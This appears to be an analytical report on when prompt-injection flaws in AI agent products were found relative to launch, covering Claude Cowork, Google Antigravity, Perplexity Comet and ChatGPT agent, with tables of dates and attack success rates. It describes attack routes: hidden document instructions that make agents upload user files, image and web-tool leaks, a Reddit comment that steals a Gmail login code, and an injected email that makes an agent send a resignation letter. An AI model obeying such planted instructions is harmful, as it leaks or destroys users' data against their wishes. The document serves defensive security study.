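The launches of autumn 2026 are too recent to sort into these groups. OpenAI launched its always-on dots on 29 September, iCloud mail and calendar plugins on 27 October, and a beta for texting with a dot on 28 October. OpenAI says it and its messaging provider did "extensive penetration testing" of the texting feature with AI models and outside security firms. By 5 December, none of the three had been available for three months. Radware waited 92 days between reporting ShadowLeak and publishing it. A researcher who reported a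 flaw in dots during the first week and waited as long would publish around New Year.

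## Flaws reported before launch and still present at release

Johann Rehberger reported a weakness in an older Anthropic product to the company on 25 October 2025. The same weakness was present in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's own computer, when Anthropic opened it on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a way to steal those files. The discovery lag is −79 days counted from Rehberger's report, or two days if counted from PromptArmor's publication, like the launch-week flaws above. A two-day lag would suggest that Anthropic's testers missed something outsiders found at once, but the earlier report raises the question of why a reported flaw was still there at launch.

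### Claude Cowork

Rehberger found a weakness in Claude's chat product, which had recently gained the ability to make network requests from the closed environment where it runs code. By default, it could reach only a short list of sites, described as sources of software packages. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he explains that the list also included Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude and where customers can upload files. Instructions hidden in a document could therefore make Claude collect a user's data, such as an earlier conversation, and upload it to the attacker's account.

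Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. SecurityWeek noted that the company reversed this decision after he published. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that leaks of this kind are in scope for reporting and that it should not have closed the ticket. This correction was about which reports are in scope, and Rehberger mentions no promise of a repair, so some later accounts go a little too far in treating it as Anthropic accepting the flaw.

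PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack with the same route and consequence as the one in Rehberger's report, so the two findings count as one flaw. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, which blocked most outside addresses but allowed access to Anthropic's API. A document with hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's file to the attacker's account without anyone's approval. The potential harm was greater this time because Cowork could reach whole folders on the user's computer. The file stolen in the demonstration held financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

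| Event | Date | Days after first public access |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger reports the weakness in Claude's chat product | 25 Oct 2025 | −79 |
| Anthropic says such reports are in scope | 30 Oct 2025 | −74 |
| Cowork opens to Max subscribers | 12 Jan 2026 | 0 |
| PromptArmor publishes the file leak | 14 Jan 2026 | 2 |
| Cowork opens to Pro subscribers | 16 Jan 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic describes its fix | By 30 May 2026 | 138 at most |

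The launch date comes from Willison (2026), who reviewed Cowork that day. Press coverage muddled the flaw's origin. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Rehberger and PromptArmor both place it in the chat product.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had confirmed plans to update the virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 May as just published, describes the finished repair. Approving a site had also approved everything a program could do there, including uploads to any Anthropic account, although the company had thought of its approved list as a set of safe destinations. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now rejects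 requests that don't carry that machine's own credential. Rehberger had recommended much the same restriction in October, suggesting that the closed environment let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic lists the episode under "Risk we missed", credits "a third-party disclosure" and doesn't mention the October report. The people who built Cowork may well never have seen that report. The company had boasted of building the product in a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. If that timeline is right, work began around the turn of the year, about two months after an outsider had described the flaw and how to fix it.

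Fixing Cowork's virtual machine would not by itself protect the chat product where Rehberger found the route. Researchers at Oasis used the same upload interface to attack Claude.ai in 2026, according to BeyondMachines.

### Google Antigravity and Windsurf

Cowork inherited its flaw from a product of the same company, but Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, inherited several from another company's product. Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, after paying some $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the code of Windsurf, an older AI code editor. Rehberger calls Antigravity "basically the outcome" of that deal. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) supports his account, reporting that Antigravity contains the same kind of infrastructure as Windsurf and internal names that allude to Windsurf's coding agent, Cascade.

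Rehberger reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and covered the product in his Month of AI Bugs that August. A week after Antigravity's launch, he described five problems with it in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. In two of them, which he traces to Windsurf, a prompt injection makes the agent leak a project's secrets, either through its tool for reading web pages or by loading an image. Antigravity also runs tools from connected MCP servers without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* had described the same problem in Windsurf in August.

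The invisible-text problem came from Google's own model, Gemini, which follows instructions written in characters that people can't see. Rehberger first reported this to Google when its chatbot was still Bard. The remaining problem is that Antigravity by default lets the model judge which commands are safe to run, and Rehberger doesn't trace this to an earlier product.

Others warned Windsurf too. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) records a report on 15 July about a leak through the same page-reading tool. On 5 September Tenable suggested requiring the user's approval before the tool runs. It published on 14 October with no fix available, 35 days before Antigravity opened. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes another Windsurf leak, which was reported on 1 August and published on 17 October without any reply from the vendor.

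Other researchers found flaws in Antigravity that nobody had reported in Windsurf. On 19 November the security company Mindgard discovered that a malicious project could make the agent alter Antigravity's settings. The attacker's code then ran every time the program started, even after a reinstall or with no project open. According to the day-by-day record in Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", writing that "we already know about this issue", and pointed to a public page of known issues. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day.

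Google's known-issues page had two entries, both for prompt injection. One covered data leaks. The other covered commands that the agent ran on its own when the user's settings allowed it, and Google asked researchers to report cases where that setting was off. Mindgard's attack worked with the setting off. On 25 November, Google broadened the data-leak entry from one route to "multiple vectors" without telling Mindgard, but the new text still didn't cover a lasting change to the program's settings. Later that day, Google passed Mindgard's report to the product team, with an initial opinion that the flaw was not severe enough for a reward.

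The flaw Mindgard reported may already have been in the shared code before its report. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 CVE entry that describes attackers using a web page to change the same kind of settings in Windsurf. It counts as a separate finding because the attack reaches the same result by a different route.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a web page can make Antigravity's browser agent leak a user's credentials. Google's default list of sites for that agent included one where anyone can log incoming visits. Magid and Kupchik found a page in the Mac version that exposed the user's login token to the local network. Google fixed this in January 2026 and paid a bounty but issued no CVE. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, describes a flaw that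 Pillar Security found in the agent's file search. The tool passed its search text unchecked to another program, so a prompt injection could run an attacker's commands even in Secure Mode, the strictest setting. Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and Google accepted the report on 24 January and marked it fixed on 28 February.

| Antigravity flaw | Earlier record | Lag in days | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
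| Page-reading tool leaks secrets | Report to Windsurf, May 2025 | −201 to −171 | Windsurf |
| Loading an image leaks secrets | Report to Windsurf, May 2025 | −201 to −171 | Windsurf |
| MCP tools run without approval | Post on Windsurf, Aug 2025 | −79 or earlier | Windsurf, judging by the match |
| Model obeys invisible text | Report to Google in Bard's time | Negative, no exact date | Gemini |
| Model decides which commands are safe | None named | 7 at most | Unclear |
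| Lasting change to settings (Mindgard) | None before launch | 1 | New report, possibly old code |
| Browser agent leaks credentials (PromptArmor) | None named | 7 at most | New report |
| Login token exposed on the network (Magid and Kupchik) | None named | 74 at most | New report |
| File search runs commands (Lisichkin) | None named | 50 at most | New report, origin of the tool unclear |

Four of the nine were on record before launch. A tally based only on Antigravity's own disclosures would put all nine after it.

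Google's position differs slightly from Anthropic's. The Windsurf reports went to Windsurf, and it is not publicly known whether anyone passed them on to Google. Rehberger guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard. But his August posts and both October advisories were public, and the invisible-text report had gone to Google itself.

### The vendors' reasons, set against the dates

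Anthropic and Google both disclosed the general risk. Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, wrote that agent safety "is still an active area of development in the industry", and told users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. It initially limited Cowork to subscribers paying $100 or more a month. Google showed new Antigravity users a warning about data leaks. People who go ahead after such a warning have accepted some risk, and limiting a release to fewer users limits the damage a flaw can do.

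Cowork's audience stayed small for four days. Willison notes that Anthropic let in $20 subscribers on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor's demonstration. Anthropic gives no date for its fix, so those users may have been exposed to the same flaw. The warning to look out for prompt injection was also too general to help much, because users would not learn from it about the particular route for data to leave that Rehberger had pointed to in October. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to spot suspicious actions. Anthropic was meanwhile encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops.

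The "intended behavior" ruling is more defensible than its critics allow. A coding agent has to read a project's files and act on them, and before it starts, the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the project's authors. If the project is malicious, one can argue that the user misplaced their trust and the program did what it was built to do. Windsurf had pointed Tenable to the same dialog as a partial mitigation. The weakness in the argument is that declining to trust a project turns off the AI features in both products, so the user is mostly deciding whether to use the product at all.

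Google also reopened Mindgard's ticket within a day, and Anthropic reversed its ruling on Rehberger's report after five days. However, *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) says Google gave the same answer to another researcher, who had reported the image leak. Rehberger had reported that leak to Windsurf half a year earlier. A first ruling is therefore weak evidence of whether a flaw is real or new, and "we already know" is an awkward defence if the company knew before launch.

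A known-issues list at least tells users what is wrong. Google started this one only after researchers began reporting problems on launch day, so it can't count as notice given at release. It also discouraged private reports. PromptArmor went straight to publication because Google had said it knew about leaks of this kind. Yet the list, as Mindgard quotes it, excluded the browser agent that PromptArmor had attacked. (Willison read the page as covering that agent, which suggests that the scope was hard to follow.)

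Vendors could close the inherited leaks without a complete fix for prompt injection. Their best argument, that nobody has such a fix and a company that waited for one would never ship an agent, therefore doesn't cover these leaks. Each leak needed a way for data to get out, which ordinary engineering could block, as the checkpoint in Cowork eventually did. Tenable's proposed approval step would have done something similar for the page-reading tool, though it would have made the tool less convenient. Rehberger called the Antigravity repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". The models do resist prompt injection to some extent. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts before he found one that worked reliably, and PromptArmor needed a different scenario to show that the stronger Opus 4.5 could also fail.

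Anthropic had 74 days between its correction and Cowork's launch. After receiving Pillar's report, Google took 52 days to fix the flaw. Tenable's advisory had been public for only 35 days when Antigravity opened, which is little time for a large product, but Rehberger's August posts had been up for at least 79 days.

The remaining argument for early release is that people get a helpful tool sooner and outsiders find flaws that the vendor's staff would have missed. Google invited researchers to report bugs and promised public updates while it rolled out fixes, according to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*. Pillar's finding supports this argument, since an outsider found the flaw and Google repaired it. The argument is weaker for an inherited flaw, because the vendor could have had the information without exposing anyone. Even so,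 PromptArmor showed that local files were now at risk, and the publicity may have led Anthropic to give the repair higher priority.

### Checking a new product for inherited flaws

An outsider can do much of this check on launch day without using the product. The first step is to list what the product is built from: the vendor's earlier products, any licensed code, the underlying editor or browser, and the model. Launch posts and business news usually include most of this information. For Antigravity, the list would have been Windsurf, Microsoft's VS Code editor and Gemini.

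Launch posts can lead readers to check the wrong related product for earlier flaws. Anthropic wrote that Cowork was "built on the very same foundations" as Claude Code, but the flaw had been found in the chat product. A search for earlier reports is safer if it covers every product from the same vendor that has the relevant ability, which for Cowork was running code with network access.

The next step is to search for each item on the list, keeping only records dated before first public access. A CVE database is a reasonable place to start, but it is not enough on its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for Tenable's finding, was public on 14 October 2025, but its description misspells Windsurf as "Windsurft", so a search for the exact name could miss it. Rehberger's posts on Windsurf have no CVE numbers in their titles, and HiddenLayer's advisory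 on the product lists none. Researchers' blogs and security companies' advisory pages need a separate search, by product name and by the tool involved.

For each record found, it helps to write down the route, the consequence, the date the vendor received the report, and the date and version of any fix. A fix in the older product doesn't prove that the new one is fixed, because the new one may have started from a copy made before the fix. The vendor's release notes and known-issues page may show whether the vendor closed the route. Mindgard could show Google's changes only because it had kept the earlier text, so saving a dated copy of the known-issues page is wise.

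Public records can show that an older product still had a flaw on the day a new product launched, but establishing that the new product has the same flaw requires testing or confirmation from the vendor. On 12 October 2025, for instance, OX Security told Windsurf and Cursor that their outdated browser components contained 94 known vulnerabilities. This was a good reason to ask Google which version of those components Antigravity used, but it didn't justify counting the 94 vulnerabilities as Antigravity's.

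The search is worth repeating some months later because related flaws keep turning up. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on attacks that used legitimate features of the editors on which AI coding tools are built. The Windsurf entry that resembles Mindgard's finding did not appear until April 2026. If a match is still unresolved by then, one can ask the vendor which version closed the attack route and when.

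## What testing before launch has found

A tester needs access to an unreleased product to find new flaws in it. The results usually stay between the tester and the vendor, but a few cases are public. In the best documented one, an outside firm showed that a web page could steal a user's email through Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch. Sixteen days after the launch, another company got into a user's email in a similar way.

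### Perplexity's Comet

The AI assistant in the sidebar of Perplexity's Comet browser can read the page the user is on, search the browsing history and operate the browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack these features, which it did in April 2025. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* is an unusually full account of a test before launch.

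The testers first mapped how data could travel between the user's computer, with its cookies and browser profiles, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. Each tool the assistant could call, such as the one for fetching a web address, was a possible path between the two. A web page that could steer those tools could therefore move private data out of the user's accounts.

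The testers found four prompt injection techniques that could mislead the assistant. Text on a page could pose as directions for summarizing the page, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. The testers used these techniques to build five working attacks. In each, when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, the assistant opened the user's Gmail and sent the contents to the attacker.

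Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". If so, the April findings count as found and fixed before the public first had access. Trail of Bits doesn't describe retesting the repairs and refers readers to Perplexity for details of the changes.

Brave makes a competing browser and was building similar features into its own assistant, so it examined Comet for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that started from a comment on Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the assistant followed instructions hidden in the comment. Without any further action by the user, it read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and passed it to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

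The launch dates in the table come from PPC Land, a marketing news site. Comet opened on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waitlist, and became free for everyone on 2 October.

| Event | Date | Days from first public access | Days from wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits audits Comet | April 2025 | −99 to −70 | −184 to −155 |
| Comet opens to Max subscribers and some of the waitlist | 9 July 2025 | 0 | −85 |
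| Brave finds and reports its attack | 25 July 2025 | 16 | −69 |
| Perplexity makes a first fix | 27 July 2025 | 18 | −67 |
| Brave finds the fix incomplete | 28 July 2025 | 19 | −66 |
| Brave's last test before publication suggests a working fix | 13 Aug 2025 | 35 | −50 |
| Brave publishes | 20 Aug 2025 | 42 | −43 |
| LayerX reports an attack through a link | 27–28 Aug 2025 | 49 to 50 | −36 to −35 |
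| Brave finds an attack through screenshots | 1 Oct 2025 | 84 | −1 |
| Comet opens to everyone | 2 Oct 2025 | 85 | 0 |

Brave's first finding has a discovery lag of 16 days and counts as found during limited release. A vendor that treated 2 October as the launch could say the flaw was found 69 days before release, although paying customers had been using Comet with their own mail accounts for over two weeks when Brave found it. PPC Land's timeline mistakenly gives the publication date, 20 August, as the date Brave reported the flaw. Using that date would lengthen the lag from 16 days to 42.

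### Whether Brave found the same flaw

A regression seems unlikely. It would mean that the April attacks had stopped working by launch and that a later change made them work again within 16 days. Neither Trail of Bits nor Brave reports a test showing this.

Brave's finding was new under the rule that two findings are the same flaw only if both route and consequence match, though "variant" is probably the best word for it. Both companies' attacks went from a page summary into Gmail. But the April attacks required the user to open a page the attacker controlled, and they took the user's mail. Brave's attack worked from a comment on a site the attacker didn't own, and it took over a Perplexity account.

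The underlying weakness looks the same, though. Trail of Bits traced its results to an agent that didn't treat outside content as untrusted. Brave found that Comet passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Counting underlying weaknesses instead of attacks would date this one to April, with a lag of −99 to −70 days, and group it with Cowork's as reported before launch and still present at release. Perplexity's statement could be true in a narrower sense if the company had blocked the five attacks it had seen but left the design open to new ones.

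The repairs after launch fit that reading. Perplexity made its first fix two days after Brave's report, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. By 13 August, the attack no longer appeared to work. After publishing on 20 August, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying "This vulnerability is fixed". That is hard to reconcile with Brave's update unless the statement covers only the original demonstration.

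In the April audit, one attack stopped working after the testers made a trivial correction to its text, because the assistant then detected the fraud. This helps explain why these fixes are hard to check. If an old attack fails against a repaired product, the cause may be the repair or an accident of wording, and the vendor can't tell which by running the attack again. A useful retest has to let the testers write new attacks, which is roughly what Brave ended up doing. The testers had identified the right route during the audit, at least 70 days before launch.

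Outsiders found more variants while the release was still limited. In late August the security company LayerX reported that a link could make the assistant leak email and calendar data. Perplexity allegedly answered that it saw "no security impact". On 1 October Brave found that the assistant also obeyed nearly invisible text in screenshots, and Perplexity opened Comet to everyone the next day. Perplexity could hardly have fixed that flaw overnight, but it knew by then that outsiders had been finding new ways to exploit the assistant for more than two months.

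### ChatGPT agent's launch scores

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, eight days after Comet opened. It combined Operator's browser with Deep Research and added a terminal for running code and access to connectors such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the product, includes four tests of resistance to prompt injection. Three of them also include results for two versions of Operator.

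| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, o3 version | Operator, 4o version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | No figure | No figure |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

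The model resisted attacks in 99.5% of the examples that OpenAI generated artificially and in 95% of cases from scenarios that red teamers had identified. It was weakest against attacks that required the agent to collect private data, failing in one case in three. The attacks on Comet were of this kind, since the assistant had to open Gmail before it could leak anything.

The new agent did slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator on both data theft tests. It also had more tools, which OpenAI acknowledged could make a successful injection more harmful than in its earlier products.

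OpenAI cautions that the results "test only the model's behavior, not our full end-to-end stack". The rest included monitors that looked for injections, approval prompts, and a mode that paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. OpenAI also limited what the terminal could download, and switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an injection couldn't steal stored memories. The complete product should therefore have leaked less often than the model alone, but OpenAI gives no attack success rate for it.

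OpenAI measured how often the agent asked for approval before acting, which guards against the agent's own mistakes. The agent asked before 91% of the actions that required approval, though OpenAI believes the true rate is higher because the test had limitations. It asked every time before making payments or changing file permissions.

Several outside security-testing organizations also attacked the agent before launch, focusing on data theft. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid guiding attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means that, as with the plugins, outsiders can't tell which later findings the company already knew about.

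### What CAISI found in the released product

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, also had access to ChatGPT agent before launch. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used that access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the version customers were using and found two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before.

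Both were traditional software flaws, and at first CAISI thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Further analysis showed that a prompt injection could get past those protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

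Testing only the software or only the model would probably have missed this attack. Someone checking the software could have found both errors and rated them harmless, as CAISI initially did. The four model scores in the system card measure whether the model obeys injected text, but not what an attacker could then reach through a software error. CAISI's team had experience in both fields and used ChatGPT agent itself to help look for the flaws.

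OpenAI dates this collaboration to July 2025 but doesn't give the day of either discovery. If CAISI found the flaws that month, the lag is between 0 and 14 days. It can't be more than 57 days, because OpenAI published on 12 September. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, much faster than Perplexity dealt with Brave's report. Fixing the software errors may have been enough to break the attack chain, even if the model was still vulnerable to prompt injection.

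Early access seems to have contributed to the discovery, since CAISI already understood the architecture when it began attacking. Customers still had the flawed version before the discovery. If the July dating is right, launching two weeks later might have prevented that, although nobody could have known in advance that the search would be so quick.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) much deeper access for separate tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, UK AISI could work with unreleased prototypes, read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and have individual protections switched off to examine the others. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, some about product settings that let harmful content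 in or out without triggering moderation.

This work concerned users who try to misuse the model, so the number of reports doesn't indicate how many integration flaws similar access would reveal. The method would be easy to apply to integrations. UK AISI began testing ChatGPT agent about two months before launch, which allowed for repeated repairs, whereas CAISI attacked it after release. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before deployment.

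### An automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched on 21 October 2025, according to PPC Land. Outsiders found flaws within days, as described earlier. On 22 December OpenAI announced that its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injection and that an update to resist it had reached all Atlas users. OpenAI didn't give the date of the discovery in the announcement, so the lag between launch and discovery is at most 62 days.

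OpenAI trained a language model to attack its agent by rewarding the model for injections that succeeded. Before settling on an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the target agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. Outsiders have much less information because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent comes across the email and instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says the automated attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. It also says the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

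So human testers had missed something that a vendor's own tool could find. That tool, unlike an open bug bounty, didn't need a public product to attack. OpenAI controlled the model, the defenses and the simulator, so in principle it could have run the same search before October. It may not have had a good enough automated attacker by then. OpenAI says only that it was building defenses "long before" the launch.

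A later comparison suggests that human red teams miss many successful attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its more recent automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of an arena for prompt injection attacks, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. The arena came from a team led by Mateusz Dziemian of the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and UK AISI, describe a public prompt injection competition.

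GPT-Red has also worked against a real agent, a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red got the machine to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. This allows some flaws to be found before launch, since a new model can learn from failures that automated attacks found in an older one.

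### Current attack success rates

The GPT-5.6 models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's older test of known injection attacks through connectors, with Sol and the smaller Terra at 1.000, according to the security company NeuralTrust. On 3 August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red to the system card. Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attacker prompted it directly. When the attacker's instructions arrived in outside content, such as emails, web pages or tool responses, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for the smallest model, Luna.

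Both sets of results can be right, because the connector test used known attacks and GPT-Red looks for new ones. OpenAI dropped the connector test from its next major system card, saying that recent models had saturated it. That card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold drop.

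OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of automated attackers that it used in this test, so an outside test is a useful check. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions on coding, computer use and other tool use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Both tests show an improvement, but it is much smaller on Gray Swan's. The table lists the two measures separately because OpenAI's is an average per attempt, while Gray Swan's allows an attacker 15 tries.

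| Model | OpenAI's indirect test, average per attempt | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No figure | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No figure | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No figure | 2.6% |
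| Claude Opus 5 | No figure | 2.0% |

The smaller GPT-6 models have higher attack rates than Astra. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, when it moved ChatGPT to those two models. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their resistance to indirect injection as 97.13% and 95.80%, from which the attack rates in the table are calculated. Free users get Luna, whose attack rate is 20 times that of Astra, the model that runs OpenAI's always-on dots. Luna's rate is also higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, though OpenAI warns against close comparison between cards because its tests change.

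Attack success rates for Anthropic's models are lower still. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time. Anthropic says Mythos 5 held the previous record on that benchmark. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic says prompt injection is the area of agent safety that improved most over Opus 4.8. The Gray Swan figures for Claude and GPT models are only roughly comparable, since the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

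A model can resist every attack in one setting and fail often in another. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 also withstood the public email challenge described earlier, but Willison still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

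OpenAI's newer tests show a similar spread for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to draw out bad behavior, so the 52% isn't an estimate of ordinary risk. Still, Sol did far worse here than on another set of planted instructions, where it averaged 3.77%.

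Google's published figures are harder to compare with these. Google DeepMind found that, in an email scenario, a type of attack that keeps revising its text until it works succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Both models are several generations old. Google says it keeps looking for new attacks on Gemini in its Workspace products through internal and external programs.

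PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside benchmark that includes the current Gemini 4 Carbon, measures attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Carbon. The company built its attacks from methods it had seen used in practice, so Carbon's perfect scores on other benchmarks may partly reflect which attacks those benchmarks contain.

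A score can also go out of date within days. On 6 August 2026, three days after the GPT-Red results came out, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. For a while, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in chat and another in the products that do most of the work with tools. The GPT-6 figures are also dated, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduced successors to Astra and Sol on 17 November.

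## What betas and research previews catch

Before launch, testers usually work with accounts and computers they set up for the tests. In a limited release, customers use their own, with mailboxes that hold years of messages from strangers and browsers that run other extensions. They also connect tools in combinations the vendor never planned. Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT, for example, needed two plugins from different developers.

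Some security flaws are discovered by accident during a beta, when a customer notices something odd and complains. Deliberate attacks are less likely to show up then, because someone who finds a way to steal mail through a product with 1,000 users gains little by using it and can wait until the product has millions.

A small group of users also seldom runs into rare conditions. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, the chance that it affects anyone in a pilot of 1,000 is:

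1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

A beta with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of encountering a fault that affects one user in 10,000, and somebody still has to notice it. A pilot of 1,000 people with no incidents rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a product with 3 million users, 0.3% is 9,000 people. These figures assume that a fault strikes users independently and at random. An attacker deliberately creates the rare conditions that trigger a fault, so a pilot with no incidents is even weaker evidence about attacks.

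### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click and fill in forms using the customer's own logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date its launch to 26 August 2025, when 1,000 Max plan subscribers got access. Anthropic called them trusted users, but they came from a waitlist and used their own accounts, so this was the first public access.

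According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company hoped to learn about conditions that internal testing couldn't reproduce: the requests people make, the sites they visit and the way malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use what it saw to improve its models, permission controls and classifiers, which are programs that scan for suspicious instructions.

The same post reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new protections, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for mail to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking with the user. Anthropic then changed Claude's standing instructions, blocked some categories of website and began adding classifiers. The success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, it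 fell from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic published these figures in the post announcing the pilot, but they all came from its own red teaming, before any pilot user had the extension. They describe an autonomous mode in which Claude acted without the usual approvals. By default, Claude asked before high-risk steps such as buying or publishing, so the rate for a careful user should have been lower. Willison still called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection.

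Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Days after first public access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Aug 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 0 |
| 16 Sept 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | 21 |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Everyone on Max who was still on the waitlist | 34 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | All Max subscribers | 90 |
| 18 Dec 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | 114 |
| 26 Aug 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | 365 |

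The last date, which comes from Anthropic's blog index, marks a change in the label and some features but not the audience, so 18 December 2025 is the better date for wide release. Someone who counts free users as ordinary customers would say the extension has never had a wide release.

### What came out of the pilot

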